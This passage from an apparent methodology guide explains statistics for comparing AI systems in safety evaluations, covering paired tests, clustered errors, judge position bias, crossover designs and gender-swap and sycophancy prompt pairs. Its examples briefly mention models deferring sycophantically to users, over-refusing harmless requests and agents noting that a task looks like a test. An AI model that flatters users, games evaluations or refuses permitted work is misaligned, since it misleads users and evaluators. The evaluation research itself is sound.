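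On most tests, the variance of the paired difference turned out to be about the same as the variance of one model's scores:

Var(A − B) ≈ Var(A)

For two systems with equal variances, this rule of thumb gives half the unpaired variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.5, in the middle of the range Anthropic reported. The rule is useful for planning when no item-by-item results exist. For compliance rates of 12% and 8%, it gives a variance between 0.074 and 0.106, so an evaluator would plan for roughly 360 to 520 prompts to detect a 4-point gap. With the actual variance in the example, about 320 prompts were enough.

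Wang offers a simple model that would produce the rule. Suppose both systems have the same expected score on each question, and these expected scores follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the overall accuracy. Most questions are then answered correctly either nearly always or almost never. Half of each system's variance is item variation, which pairing cancels completely. The other half is answer variation, which adds across the two systems, so the paired difference has the same variance as one system. The model doesn't explain why, on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, the rule also held at a low temperature, where item variation was the larger part.

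In most tests at ordinary temperatures, answer variation was larger than the item variation left after pairing. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, the standard error due to items was typically less than half the standard error due to answers. Averaging repeated answers can therefore reduce the total standard error a lot. Wang calculates this effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at an accuracy of about 50%.

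| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing and averaging each help only moderately on their own, because each leaves in place the half of the variance that the other removes.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) is compatible with this finding, although it seems to contradict it. On the knowledge test MMLU, it attributes about 80% of the variance to the items and recommends adding items first. That figure describes accuracy scores rather than differences between systems, and it comes from a design that already averages eight repeats of each of four prompt wordings.

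The more serious limit is that all of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, and refusals may behave differently. If each system is weak on a different subject, item variation will be much larger than run-to-run variation, and repeating answers will help little. Larsen shows that refusals vary from run to run, but not how this compares with the item variation between two systems.

An evaluator can estimate answer variation and item variation by asking each system every prompt twice. For yes-or-no scores, a system's answer variation is half the share of prompts on which its two answers disagree. If A's answers disagree on 6% of prompts, its answer variation, σ<sub>A</sub>², is about 0.03. The evaluator then subtracts both systems' answer variation from the variance of the single-answer differences to get the item variation.

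Estimates of item variation from averaged scores need a correction, because an average of five answers still contains a fifth of the answer variation. On MATH500, with five answers per question, Wang found that the uncorrected estimate of paired item variation was typically off by 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

### Setting the temperature to zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of answer variation, although this might take less computation than collecting repeated answers. At that setting, each system gives nearly the same answer every time. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Item variation is then 1/12 and answer variation 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every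 chance below it becomes 0.

Answer variation disappears, but item variation triples to 1/4. The total is the same as for one answer at the normal temperature, but averaging repeated answers can no longer reduce it. At the normal temperature, averaging four answers per question would have halved the total.

A temperature of zero can also bias the score. If a model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its true average is 2/3, but it scores 3/4 at temperature zero. In a safety test, this bias could hide a real danger. Suppose that in ordinary use a system complies with each of 100 harmful prompts 10% of the time, and its first word settles whether it complies. At temperature zero, it would refuse all 100.

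For tests with one-word answers, Miller recommends using the model's probability for the right answer as the score. This eliminates variation between repeated answers without changing the average score. Scoring most refusal tests requires the whole reply, so the method seldom applies to them.

### Giving both systems the same random draws

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) pair the random numbers used to generate replies as well as the prompts. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or word fragment), and a sampler then uses random numbers to pick one. In the version they use, the sampler adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest sum. Coupled generation gives both systems the same random numbers, so a token that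 gets a high number in A's reply gets the same high number in B's.

Suppose A complies with a prompt 30% of the time and B 20%, and the first token determines whether each system complies. With separate random draws, the two systems differ in 38% of trials. With shared draws, B complies only when A does, so they differ in 10% of trials. The expected gap is 10 points either way, but the variance of the difference falls from 0.37 to 0.09.

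Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested the method by comparing two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on multiple-choice computer science questions. With coupling, they needed 40% fewer samples for the same precision. The reduction reached 75% for some very similar models, but there was no reduction for very different ones. On mathematics problems and programming tasks, coupling helped only when the models were similar, such as a model and a compressed copy of it. This is probably because replies that differ in one early word soon diverge, and the same random numbers then no longer lead to the same words.

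Wang calls fixing the random seed brittle and writes that it works only on the exact same model. The results for compressed copies suggest that this is too strong, but the evaluator does need the next-token probabilities and control over the sampler, and the two models must share a token vocabulary. Outside testers of a commercial product usually receive only the finished text, so coupling mainly suits developers who compare versions of their own model. Its value for refusal tests is still unknown.

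### Items that come from the same source

The standard errors so far assume that the prompts are unrelated. Prompts in safety tests are often related, because writing ten variants of a harmful request is much easier than thinking of ten new requests. An evaluator might turn each of 30 requests into ten prompts, such as a role play, a coding exercise and a translation. The resulting 300 prompts may contain little more information than the original 30 requests.

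Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which the variance grows. It equals 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per source and r is the correlation between items from the same source. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses this formula and earlier results to plan tests of language models. In a paired comparison, r is the correlation between the score differences, so it is high if a request that separates A from B in one wording also does so in others.

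The next table applies this to the 4-point gap, supposing that the 300 prompts were ten variants each of 30 requests.

| r | Design effect | Equivalent number of unrelated prompts | Standard error of the gap | z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.47 points | 2.72 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 158 | 2.03 points | 1.97 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 55 | 3.45 points | 1.16 |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 4.66 points | 0.86 |

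Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces the result to borderline significance. McNemar's test has the same problem because ten variants of one request are not independent.

The evaluator doesn't have to guess r. Miller gives a clustered standard error for paired differences, which estimates the effect from the data:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ<sub>c</sub> ( Σ<sub>i</sub> (d<sub>ic</sub> − d̄) )² )

Here d<sub>ic</sub> is the difference on item i from source c, and d̄ is the average difference. The formula adds up the deviations within each source before squaring them. Suppose only A complied with a certain request, in all ten wordings. Each difference is 1, which is 0.96 above the average of 0.04. Squaring the ten deviations separately, as in the ordinary formula, gives a total of 9.2, while squaring their sum, as in the clustered formula, gives 92. If only A had complied with five of the wordings and only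 B with the other five, the deviations would almost cancel and the square of their sum would be close to zero.

Miller computed the correction for Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each passage, and MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. The last column below shows the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Sources | Clustered error divided by ordinary error | Equivalent number of unrelated questions |
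| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 700 |

RACE-H has far fewer questions than DROP, but its effective sample size (the number of unrelated questions that would give the same precision) is nearly three times as large. These ratios apply to a single model's score. In a paired comparison, subtracting one system's score from the other's removes whatever makes a passage hard for both, so the correction will often be smaller. It stays large when one system has a weakness that the other lacks, which is fairly common in safety testing.

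Variants are still worth writing if the evaluator wants to know whether wording matters, but they can't replace new requests. The clustered formula also needs a reasonable number of source requests. With 60 variants of each of five requests, the evaluator would be estimating a variance from five numbers, and no formula can make such a test reliable.

### More than two systems

Six systems make 15 pairs and 20 systems make 190. If an evaluator tests every pair at the 5% level, some pairs will look different by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. Testing all six pairs produced at least one false difference in 19% of the simulations. The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent, but they overlap because each model appears in three of them.

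The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 15 pairs, a p-value has to be below 0.0033. In the simulation, this brought the rate of false alarms down to 4%. Holm's correction is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/15, the next with 0.05/14 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is above its threshold.

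Mandujano Reyes also sets out a single statistical model for any number of systems. Each score is the sum of four parts:

score = overall average + system effect + item effect + remainder

The item effect is the same for every system, so estimating and removing it serves the same purpose with six systems as subtraction does with two. With exactly two systems, the result is identical to the paired test. The evaluator first tests whether the systems differ, and compares individual pairs, with a correction for multiple comparisons, only if that test finds a difference. If the items come in groups, the statistical model includes a further term for each group. The item and group effects are "random effects", which the model treats as draws from a larger population, much as Miller treats the questions.

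The paper tries this on six open models of similar ability and 1,497 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that covers 14 subjects. The models' accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without a correction, but only three did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Two of those three remained significant under the random-effects model. The third just missed, with a p-value of 0.0034 against the threshold of 0.0033, which is too narrow a margin to base a ranking on.

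Pairing made less difference here than in Wang's data. Unpaired tests also found 5 significant pairs before correction, and the standard errors imply a correlation of only about 0.35. But pairing lowered the p-value for the test of whether the six models differ at all from 0.013 to 0.0005.

The item effect is easy to leave out by accident. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with a term for the subject but none for the individual question. The standard error for a difference between two AI models was 1.57 points, about what an unpaired analysis would give. Adding the question term reduced it to 1.30, close to the 1.28 from the ordinary paired test.

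The model also treats yes-or-no scores as continuous. This caused no visible problem on MMLU-Pro, where a rank-based test agreed, but it is riskier when only a few replies in a thousand are harmful. An evaluator can then run an exact McNemar test on each pair of systems and correct for multiple comparisons, though the correction raises the number of discordant items needed for significance. With a single pair, six can be enough if they all favor the same system. With a Bonferroni correction, the minimum rises to ten for 15 pairs and 13 for 190 pairs.

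For rare failures, that may make it impossible to detect a difference in any comparison. The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. A developer with six successive versions of a model may only need to compare each version with the one before it, which takes 5 tests instead of 15 and allows a threshold of 0.01 instead of 0.0033.

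## Swapping the order in which conditions are presented

When the same patient, prompt or task receives two conditions, one usually comes first, and the order can affect the scores. A patient may sleep better in the second week of a trial because the weather has cooled. A judge model that compares two answers may favour the one presented first. If condition A always comes first, the measured difference between A and B includes any effect of order.

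A crossover design randomly assigns some units to receive condition A then B, and others to receive B then A. A unit is whatever receives both conditions. Using both orders so that any effect of order cancels is called counterbalancing.

### The crossover estimate

Suppose the average score is a under condition A and b under condition B, and second position adds p to either score.

| Group | First score | Second score | First minus second |
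| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A then B | a | b + p | a − b − p |
| B then A | b | a + p | b − a − p |

The estimate is half the difference between the two groups' averages in the last column:

½ [(a − b − p) − (b − a − p)] = a − b

The position effect p cancels, however large it is, as long as it is the same for A and B.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2015), in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis*, illustrate this with ten invented patients. The five who took A first averaged 30.6 on A and 21.0 on B, a difference of 9.6 between the first period and the second. The five who took B first averaged 22.2 on B and 30.0 on A, a difference of −7.8. The estimated effect of A compared with B is half the gap between these two differences, or 8.7. If all the patients had taken the treatments in the same order, the trial would have reported 9.6 with A first or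 7.8 with B first.

Carryover, an effect of the first condition on the second score, is harder to remove. Let c<sub>A</sub> be what A adds to the B score that follows it, and c<sub>B</sub> what B adds to the A score that follows it. The first-minus-second averages become a − b − p − c<sub>A</sub> and b − a − p − c<sub>B</sub>, and half their difference is:

(a − b) − ½ (c<sub>A</sub> − c<sub>B</sub>)

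Equal carryovers cancel, as p does, but unequal ones bias the estimate by half their difference, and adding more units doesn't reduce that bias. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease*, simulated trials in which a treatment raised scores by 2 points and carried 1 point over into the next period, while the control carried over nothing. Every score also fell by 2 points in the second period. That fall cancelled, but the standard analysis estimated the treatment effect at 1.5 on average instead of 2.

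### Washout, and why testing for carryover backfires

Doctors try to prevent carryover with a washout period, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. The sleeping-drug trial that Student analysed had no such gap. Li and colleagues reviewed 83 glaucoma trials. Researchers used a washout in 34 of them and explained why they didn't need one in another 13.

For many years, textbooks advised testing for carryover and using the result to choose the analysis. Each patient receives both treatments, so the two groups should have the same average total over both periods unless the carryovers differ. If the totals differed significantly, statisticians compared only the first-period scores. Otherwise, they used the crossover estimate.

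This two-stage procedure produces more false findings than ignoring carryover. Senn (2020), in *Testing Times*, simulated 1,000 trials with no treatment effect and no carryover. The crossover analysis alone gave 50 significant results, as expected of a 5% test, while the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was falsely significant in 99 trials, and in 48 of those the comparison of first scores also was.

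The procedure is flawed because both tests use the first scores. If chance puts the healthier patients in one group, that group's higher totals look like carryover and its higher first scores look like a treatment effect. The procedure therefore abandons the within-patient comparison in the trials where it is most needed. Peter Freeman exposed this flaw in 1989, but Senn was still warning against the procedure in *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (2022).

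Statisticians disagree about what to do instead. Sparrow and colleagues recommend estimating carryover and the treatment effect together, using a measurement taken before the trial starts. In their simulation this removed the bias, but in one version it tripled the variance of the estimate and cut the chance of detecting the effect from 61% to 43%. In another version, where scores from the same period were more alike than scores from different periods, the chance rose. Senn argues in *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?* that the usual models of carryover are unrealistic and no substitute for a trial in which carryover is negligible. Designing such a trial seems better for AI evaluation, because an evaluator can often restore the exact starting state, which a doctor cannot do with a patient.

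### Judges that compare two answers

Suppose an evaluator asks a judge model which of two systems gave the safer reply to each of many prompts. System A wins 70% of the time when its reply comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average, 55%, is the judge's preference for A. Half the difference between the two rates, 15 percentage points, is the position effect. An evaluator who used only one order would report that A wins 70% of comparisons or loses 60% of them, depending on the order.

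The crossover formula gives the same answer. With A first, the first reply leads the second by 70 to 30, or 40 points. With B first, the first reply leads by 60 to 40, or 20 points. Half the difference between these two leads is 10 points, which matches A's overall lead of 55 to 45.

The evaluator can show a judge every pair of replies in both orders, in separate conversations, so that nothing carries over from one judgement to the next, as it might with a patient who receives two treatments in turn. If the budget allows only one judgement per pair, system A's reply should come first in a random half of the pairs. The position effect then cancels in the average, although the evaluator can't tell which individual verdicts depended on it.

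Researchers began studying position bias in judge models in 2023. By 2024, they had found that it was strongest when the two answers were close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). More recent studies usually report the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes when the answers swap places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested three small judges on 1,120 pairs of answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a standard test for judges, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports figures for four open models.

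| Study | Judge | Flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* | Llama 3 8B | 76.2% |
| | Qwen3 4B | 44.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25.3% |
| *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* | Qwen3 1.7B | 32.0% |
| | MiniMax models | 11.7% to 14.7% |
| *Who Judges Matters* | Gemma | 78.8% |
| | Yi | 53.4% |
| | Llama | 47.3% |
| | Qwen | 42.1% |

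The studies used different answers, so the rows are comparable only within a study. Among the eight judges tested on LLMBar, the more accurate ones flipped less often, with a correlation of −0.96 between accuracy and flip rate.

A flip doesn't prove position bias, because some verdicts change even when the order stays the same. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) repeated the same comparisons many times and found that GPT-4o-mini's flip rate ranged from 0% to 46%, depending on the question. *Who Judges Matters* gives a way to distinguish this random variation from position bias in extreme cases. If a judge ignores position and picks A with probability q each time, its two verdicts differ with probability 2q(1 − q), which is never more than 50%. Gemma's flip rate of 78.8% must therefore involve position. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88% of the time would flip at about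 that rate. Qwen's flip rate of 42.1% could come from random variation alone, and the evaluator would have to repeat each order several times to find out.

*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that judges can be almost perfectly repeatable and still have severe position bias. For example, a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time it saw the same answers in the same order.

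Position bias may be less of a problem with the newest judges. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the 2026 language-model judges it tested, but found some in every "typed decision model", a cheaper kind of judge that gives a verdict without an explanation. Older models are still used as judges, and *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) detected systematic order effects when GPT-4o-mini compared summaries. Evaluators should therefore check the judge they are using for position bias.

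Swapping the order corrects only for position bias, so a judge that favors long answers will still favor them in both orders. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that position bias, unlike other judge biases, can be measured from the verdicts alone, because an evaluator can show the same pair in both orders.

### Averaging or discarding inconsistent verdicts

Suppose the 70% and 40% come from 100 pairs of replies, each judged once in each order.

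| A won in both orders | A won only when first | A won only when second | B won in both orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | 35 | 5 | 25 |

Averaging uses all 200 verdicts, of which A won 110, or 55%. Discarding the 40 pairs with inconsistent verdicts leaves 60, of which A won 35, or 58%. A leads by 10 pairs either way, but discarding exaggerates any lead because it divides it by a smaller number of pairs. If A had won 10 pairs in both orders and B none, A could still have won 55% of all verdicts (70% when presented first and 40% when second), but discarding would put its win rate at 100%.

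Some evaluators call an inconsistent pair a tie. If a tie counts as half a win for each system, the score is the same as averaging the two orders, since 35 wins plus half of 40 ties is also 55. *LaoBench* (2025), a test of models in the Lao language, averages the two orders and counts a tie as half a win.

Discarding the pairs that flip does remove the least reliable verdicts. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' verdicts matched the reference answers on 60% to 69% of the consistent pairs, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs that flipped, about what chance would give. But many of the flipped pairs are probably close contests, and a report on how two systems compare should include the cases in which they are nearly equal. Without those pairs, the results show only which system wins when the judge has a stable opinion.

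Counting a pair as a tie when the judge's verdict changes with the order can also make the judge look less accurate on tests where every pair has a correct winner. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that this rule improved Gemini Flash's accuracy by 4.7 points on one set of comparisons, but lowered every judge's accuracy by 3 to 13 points on deliberately misleading ones, because it discarded correct verdicts. Averaging the judge's probabilities across both orders, instead of its verdicts, avoids most ties, but usually improves accuracy only slightly. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) tried this with 18 judges, and only Gemini 3 Flash improved significantly, by 6.1 points on one set of pairs. Judging both orders may still be necessary when it doesn't improve accuracy, because a small bias towards the first answer can distort a comparison if one system always comes first.

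Averaging understates a judge's real preference when the judge often follows position and ignores content, because the average moves towards 50%. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by removing the position effect on the log-odds scale, where the log-odds of a probability q is the logarithm of q/(1 − q). For a single pair with win rates of 70% and 40% in the two orders, the correction only raises the estimate from 55% to 55.5%. With win rates of 99% and 40%, it raises the estimate from 69.5% to 89%. The corrected figure is right only if position shifts the log-odds by a constant amount, so an evaluator who uses this method should report the plain average as well.

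Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgements from 21 judges in both orders. For five order-sensitive judges, they then kept 95% of the comparisons in one order and swapped the other 5%. A ranking method that ignored order became much worse at predicting human preferences, while their method, which estimates each judge's position effect, stayed stable. An evaluator who can't run every comparison in both orders may therefore get most of the benefit by swapping a small random share of the pairs.

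### Multiple-choice items

Some safety tests ask the model to choose between fixed options, such as reporting a mistake or hiding it. If the safe option is always A, a model that favors the letter A will look safer than it is. As with judges, the remedy is to run each question in both orders and average the results. If a model picks the safe option 70% of the time when it is A and 40% when it is B, its preference for the safe option is 55%, and position shifts that by 15 points in either direction.

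Position bias can distort a comparison even when both systems receive identical items in the same order. According to *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, keeping the target answer in a fixed position adds a constant error to each model's score, and that error differs between models. Suppose two systems both prefer the safe option 55% of the time, but one leans 15 points towards A and the other leans 5 points away from it. If the safe option is always A, they score 70% and 50%. Pairing doesn't remove this 20-point gap, because it only controls for differences between items, and the gap comes from the systems. *GYROval* also reports that the bias remains when the model is told that the options are in random order or asked to reason step by step.

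With more than two options, the evaluator can rotate them so that each appears once in every position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) rotates options this way for 41 open models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. It shows that a common measure of position bias is exactly the product of the flip rate and the skew, or how unevenly the changing answers fall across the letters. In a two-option version of the running example, the model chooses A in both orders on 35 items and B in both orders on 5, so the flip rate is 40%. Of the answers to those 40 items, 87.5% are A, 37.5 points above an even split. The position effect is 40% of 37.5, or 15 points. A model that flipped on 40% of items but split them evenly between A and B would have a position effect of zero, although its answers would be just as unstable.

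Ok and colleagues also compared two remedies. One estimates how much a model favours each letter and divides that out. The other asks each question with the options in one order and then in reverse, and picks the option with the highest product of the two probabilities. Both roughly halved the influence of the correct answer's position on accuracy, but combining the two orders eliminated about a third of the flips, while correcting for letters eliminated almost none. Some of the improvement in stability came from models choosing the same wrong answer in every order. In a safety test, a model could similarly choose the unsafe option every time, so an evaluator should report the average score alongside the flip rate.

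An evaluator who needs only the average score may not have to repeat every item. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided option D. The average over the four runs was still very close to the original score, because the original test spread its correct answers almost evenly across the letters.

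The same problem can affect a grader that scores one reply at a time. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that graders favour scores listed in certain positions in their instructions. A safety grader that chooses among "refusal", "safe compliance" and "unsafe compliance" might do the same, so the evaluator should vary the order of the labels too.

### When order matters for the system under test

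The order of conditions matters when requests share a conversation, because the model's input for the later request includes the earlier request and the model's reply. Order doesn't matter for a model without memory if each request gets its own conversation.

Suppose a model complies with a plain harmful request 10% of the time and with a role-play version 30% of the time, each in a new conversation. An evaluator then puts both requests into one conversation, in random order. Putting the plain request first lowers compliance with the role-play version to 20%, but putting the role-play version first doesn't change compliance with the plain request. The role-play version therefore gets 20 points more compliance when it comes first and 10 points more when it comes second. The crossover estimate averages these to 15 points, but the true difference is 20. Counterbalancing doesn't cancel the carryover,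 because only the plain request causes it.

Agents that keep notes between tasks can have the same problem in separate conversations. An agent might record that a task looked like a test, then read that note before attempting the second version. Two systems can also affect each other through a shared environment, even if neither has memory. If agent A finds a password in a file and changes it, agent B can no longer misuse that password, so B's clean record is little evidence of how it would otherwise have behaved.

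The solution is to restore the starting state before every run. For a chat model, this means starting a new conversation with the memory feature off. For an agent, the evaluator must also clear its stored notes and restore the files, databases and accounts it can change, for example by starting each run from the same saved copy of a virtual machine. The two systems can also work at the same time in separate copies of the environment. Each run is then a first run, but the comparison is still paired because both systems face the same item from the same state. A medical trial that keeps only the data from the first period loses its pairing because each patient then has a score under only one treatment.

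An evaluator can check the reset by running the same system twice on the same items. If its scores differ systematically between the first and second runs, something may have carried over despite the reset. This check is best done in a pilot, so the evaluator can improve the reset before the main experiment. Using the main results to decide whether to discard the second runs would repeat the mistake of the two-stage procedure.

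Randomising the order is still worthwhile after a complete reset. The textbook chapter *Crossover trials* describes a headache trial in which every patient takes A first and B second, so that a change in the weather could be mistaken for a difference between the drugs. A company might update its model or its content filter halfway through an evaluation. If the evaluator ran all the English prompts on Monday and all the Somali ones on Friday, the update would look like an effect of language. Mixing the languages throughout the week, in random order, prevents this.

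With three conditions, rotation alone does not balance carryover. The orders ABC, BCA and CAB put each condition in each position once, but B never comes immediately before A. Adding the reversed orders CBA, ACB and BAC makes each condition follow each of the others equally often. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls such a design balanced for first-order carryover, meaning carryover from the immediately preceding condition.

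Swapping the order doesn't help if the first run causes a change that the evaluator can't undo. Li and colleagues give the example of a vaccine, which permanently alters the patient before the second treatment begins. A similar problem arises when an agent sends someone a real email, or when a human participant learns the answer to a task during the first run.

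## Prompt pairs that differ in one feature

A prompt pair is two versions of an item that should differ in only one feature. The same system receives each version in a new conversation. Whether a difference between the responses is good or bad depends on the feature.

| Feature | Example of a pair | Responses wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient's gender | The same symptoms in a 59-year-old woman and a 59-year-old man | Equal |
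| User's opinion | The user calls an action wrong, or calls it acceptable | Equal |
| Hint | A multiple-choice question with and without a remark that suggests a wrong answer | Equal |
| Harmfulness | A question about standing behind a railing at the edge of a drop, or beyond it | Different |

In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) built 9,346 gender-swapped pairs from the records of an emergency department. The model reads a short description of a patient and assigns an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The second version of each description gives the patient the opposite gender and a new first name but keeps the symptoms, vital signs and medicines the same. They left 22 patients unpaired because their complaints, such as prostate trouble, would make no sense after a swap. Equal responses are the right standard only if the changed feature should not affect the answer.

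Opinion pairs test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replay conversations in which a model has already judged whether someone's action was wrong. The user states the opposite opinion in one version, supports the model's verdict in the same words in another, and says nothing in a control version. The model then answers again.

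Hint pairs test whether the reasons a model gives for its answers are trustworthy. As Karvonen, Ong and colleagues explain in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), the evaluator puts a known cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, and then removes it. If the answer changes, the cue influenced it. Ideally, a wrong hint doesn't change the answer, but if it does, the model's explanation should at least mention the hint.

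Pairs of one harmful and one harmless request are different, because a system fails if it treats both alike. The railing question comes from *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026), which combines photographs with 57 pairs of questions that differ in one word. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) keeps the same event in both versions and asks the model either to explain it or to write advocacy, so a system can't pass by reacting to the topic alone. According to *Membrane* (2026), pairing harmful requests with similar-looking harmless ones is the established way to measure over-refusal.

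The most direct score for such pairs is the share in which the system refuses the harmful version and answers the harmless one. This share can't be calculated from the two refusal rates alone. A system that refuses 90% of the harmful versions and 10% of the harmless ones could get both right in anywhere from 80% to 90% of pairs.

### Signed difference and flip rate

Suppose a developer tests whether stating the user's nationality affects refusals. Adding the nationality to the prompt changes the outcome from answer to refusal for 10% of the requests and from refusal to answer for another 10%. The signed difference is the average of the first score minus the second score over all pairs. It is 0 because the opposite changes cancel, so the system is no stricter overall with users who state their nationality. The flip rate, which counts changes in either direction, is 20%.

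Young and Matthews report each model's flip rate and the ratio of flips where the woman got the less urgent rating to flips where the man did. The last three columns below follow from those two numbers.

| Model | Flip rate | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Signed difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | −1.8 points |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 4.4 points |
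| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 0.5 points |

Nemotron changed its rating in nearly half of the pairs, but almost equally often in each direction. DeepSeek changed its ratings much less often, and mostly to the woman's disadvantage. Among patients with chest pain, it rated the woman as less urgent in 91 pairs and the man as less urgent in 10.

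Opposite effects in different patient groups can also cancel out in the overall result. GPT-4.1 Nano's overall ratio was 1.11, which is compatible with no bias. But the ratio was 0.80 among patients aged 18 to 44, disadvantaging men, and 1.68 among those aged 65 and over, disadvantaging women.

When a question has a correct answer, the direction of a flip also separates useful changes from harmful ones. A model that changes its answer after a user objects may have corrected a mistake or deferred to the user. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) therefore records whether the original answer, the new answer and the user's opinion were correct, and reports separate flip rates for sycophancy, regression, correction and self-correction.

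Huang and Zhang found that when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently on arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones. A plain flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's capitulations.

### Flips that happen by chance

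Some flips happen even if the feature has no effect. Suppose a system complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, at random, whichever version it receives. It complies with only the first version in 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, of pairs, and with only the second in another 9%, so the outcomes differ in 18% of pairs. If the probability of complying is p for both versions, the expected flip rate is 2p(1 − p), the same formula as for a judge that ignores position.

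If the probability is p for one version and q for the other, the expected flip rate on that item is:

p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Here p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are the answer variation of the two versions, and only (p − q)² comes from the difference between them. If the feature raises compliance from 10% to 20%, the flip rate is 9% + 16% + 1%, or 26%, so the 10-point effect contributes only one point. The signed difference reveals such a shift much better. Answer variation makes it less precise but doesn't change its expected value of 10 points.

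The floor is the average of 2p(1 − p) over the items, so the evaluator can't calculate it from the overall compliance rate alone. For example, a system that always complies with the same 10% of requests and never with the rest has a compliance rate of 10%, but it never flips by chance. As with answer variation, the evaluator can estimate the floor by making every request twice.

Young and Matthews made this check with 500 patient descriptions and one model, Gemini 3 Flash, at temperature zero. Only 2 of the 499 usable pairs differed, or 0.4%, compared with 11.7% for gender swaps. (The repeats ran through a different provider, so the comparison isn't exact.)

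They did not repeat this check for the other four models, but another of their experiments suggests that some of those models have a much higher floor. They removed the name, age and gender from both versions, which should leave two identical texts. Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%, but DeepSeek's barely changed, from 12.0% to 11.9%, and Nemotron's rose from 43.8% to 63.5%. Most of the flips in those two models are therefore probably answer variation, although the paper treats them as sensitivity to gender. The direction of DeepSeek's flips is better evidence of bias. When the text included gender, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as it did the man, and when gender was removed, the two directions were equally common.

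Repeated answers make individual pairs informative too. Karvonen and colleagues collect 30 answers to each version of a prompt. In one of their cases, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function's results in 26 of 30 answers when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". With 30 answers per version, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain an 83-point drop.

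Agreement between two versions needs the same correction as disagreement. A model that picks one of two options 93% of the time, whatever the question, will give the same answer to both versions about 87% of the time. *Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) therefore subtracts the agreement that a model's general preference for an option would produce alone.

If an evaluator takes the absolute value of a signed difference, random variation will keep its average above zero even when there is no effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swapped the gender, role or education of simulated survey respondents and divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. Repeats without any swap indicated that, with 100 respondents, the absolute value of this measure would average about 0.09 if the swap had no effect.

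### An edit also changes the wording

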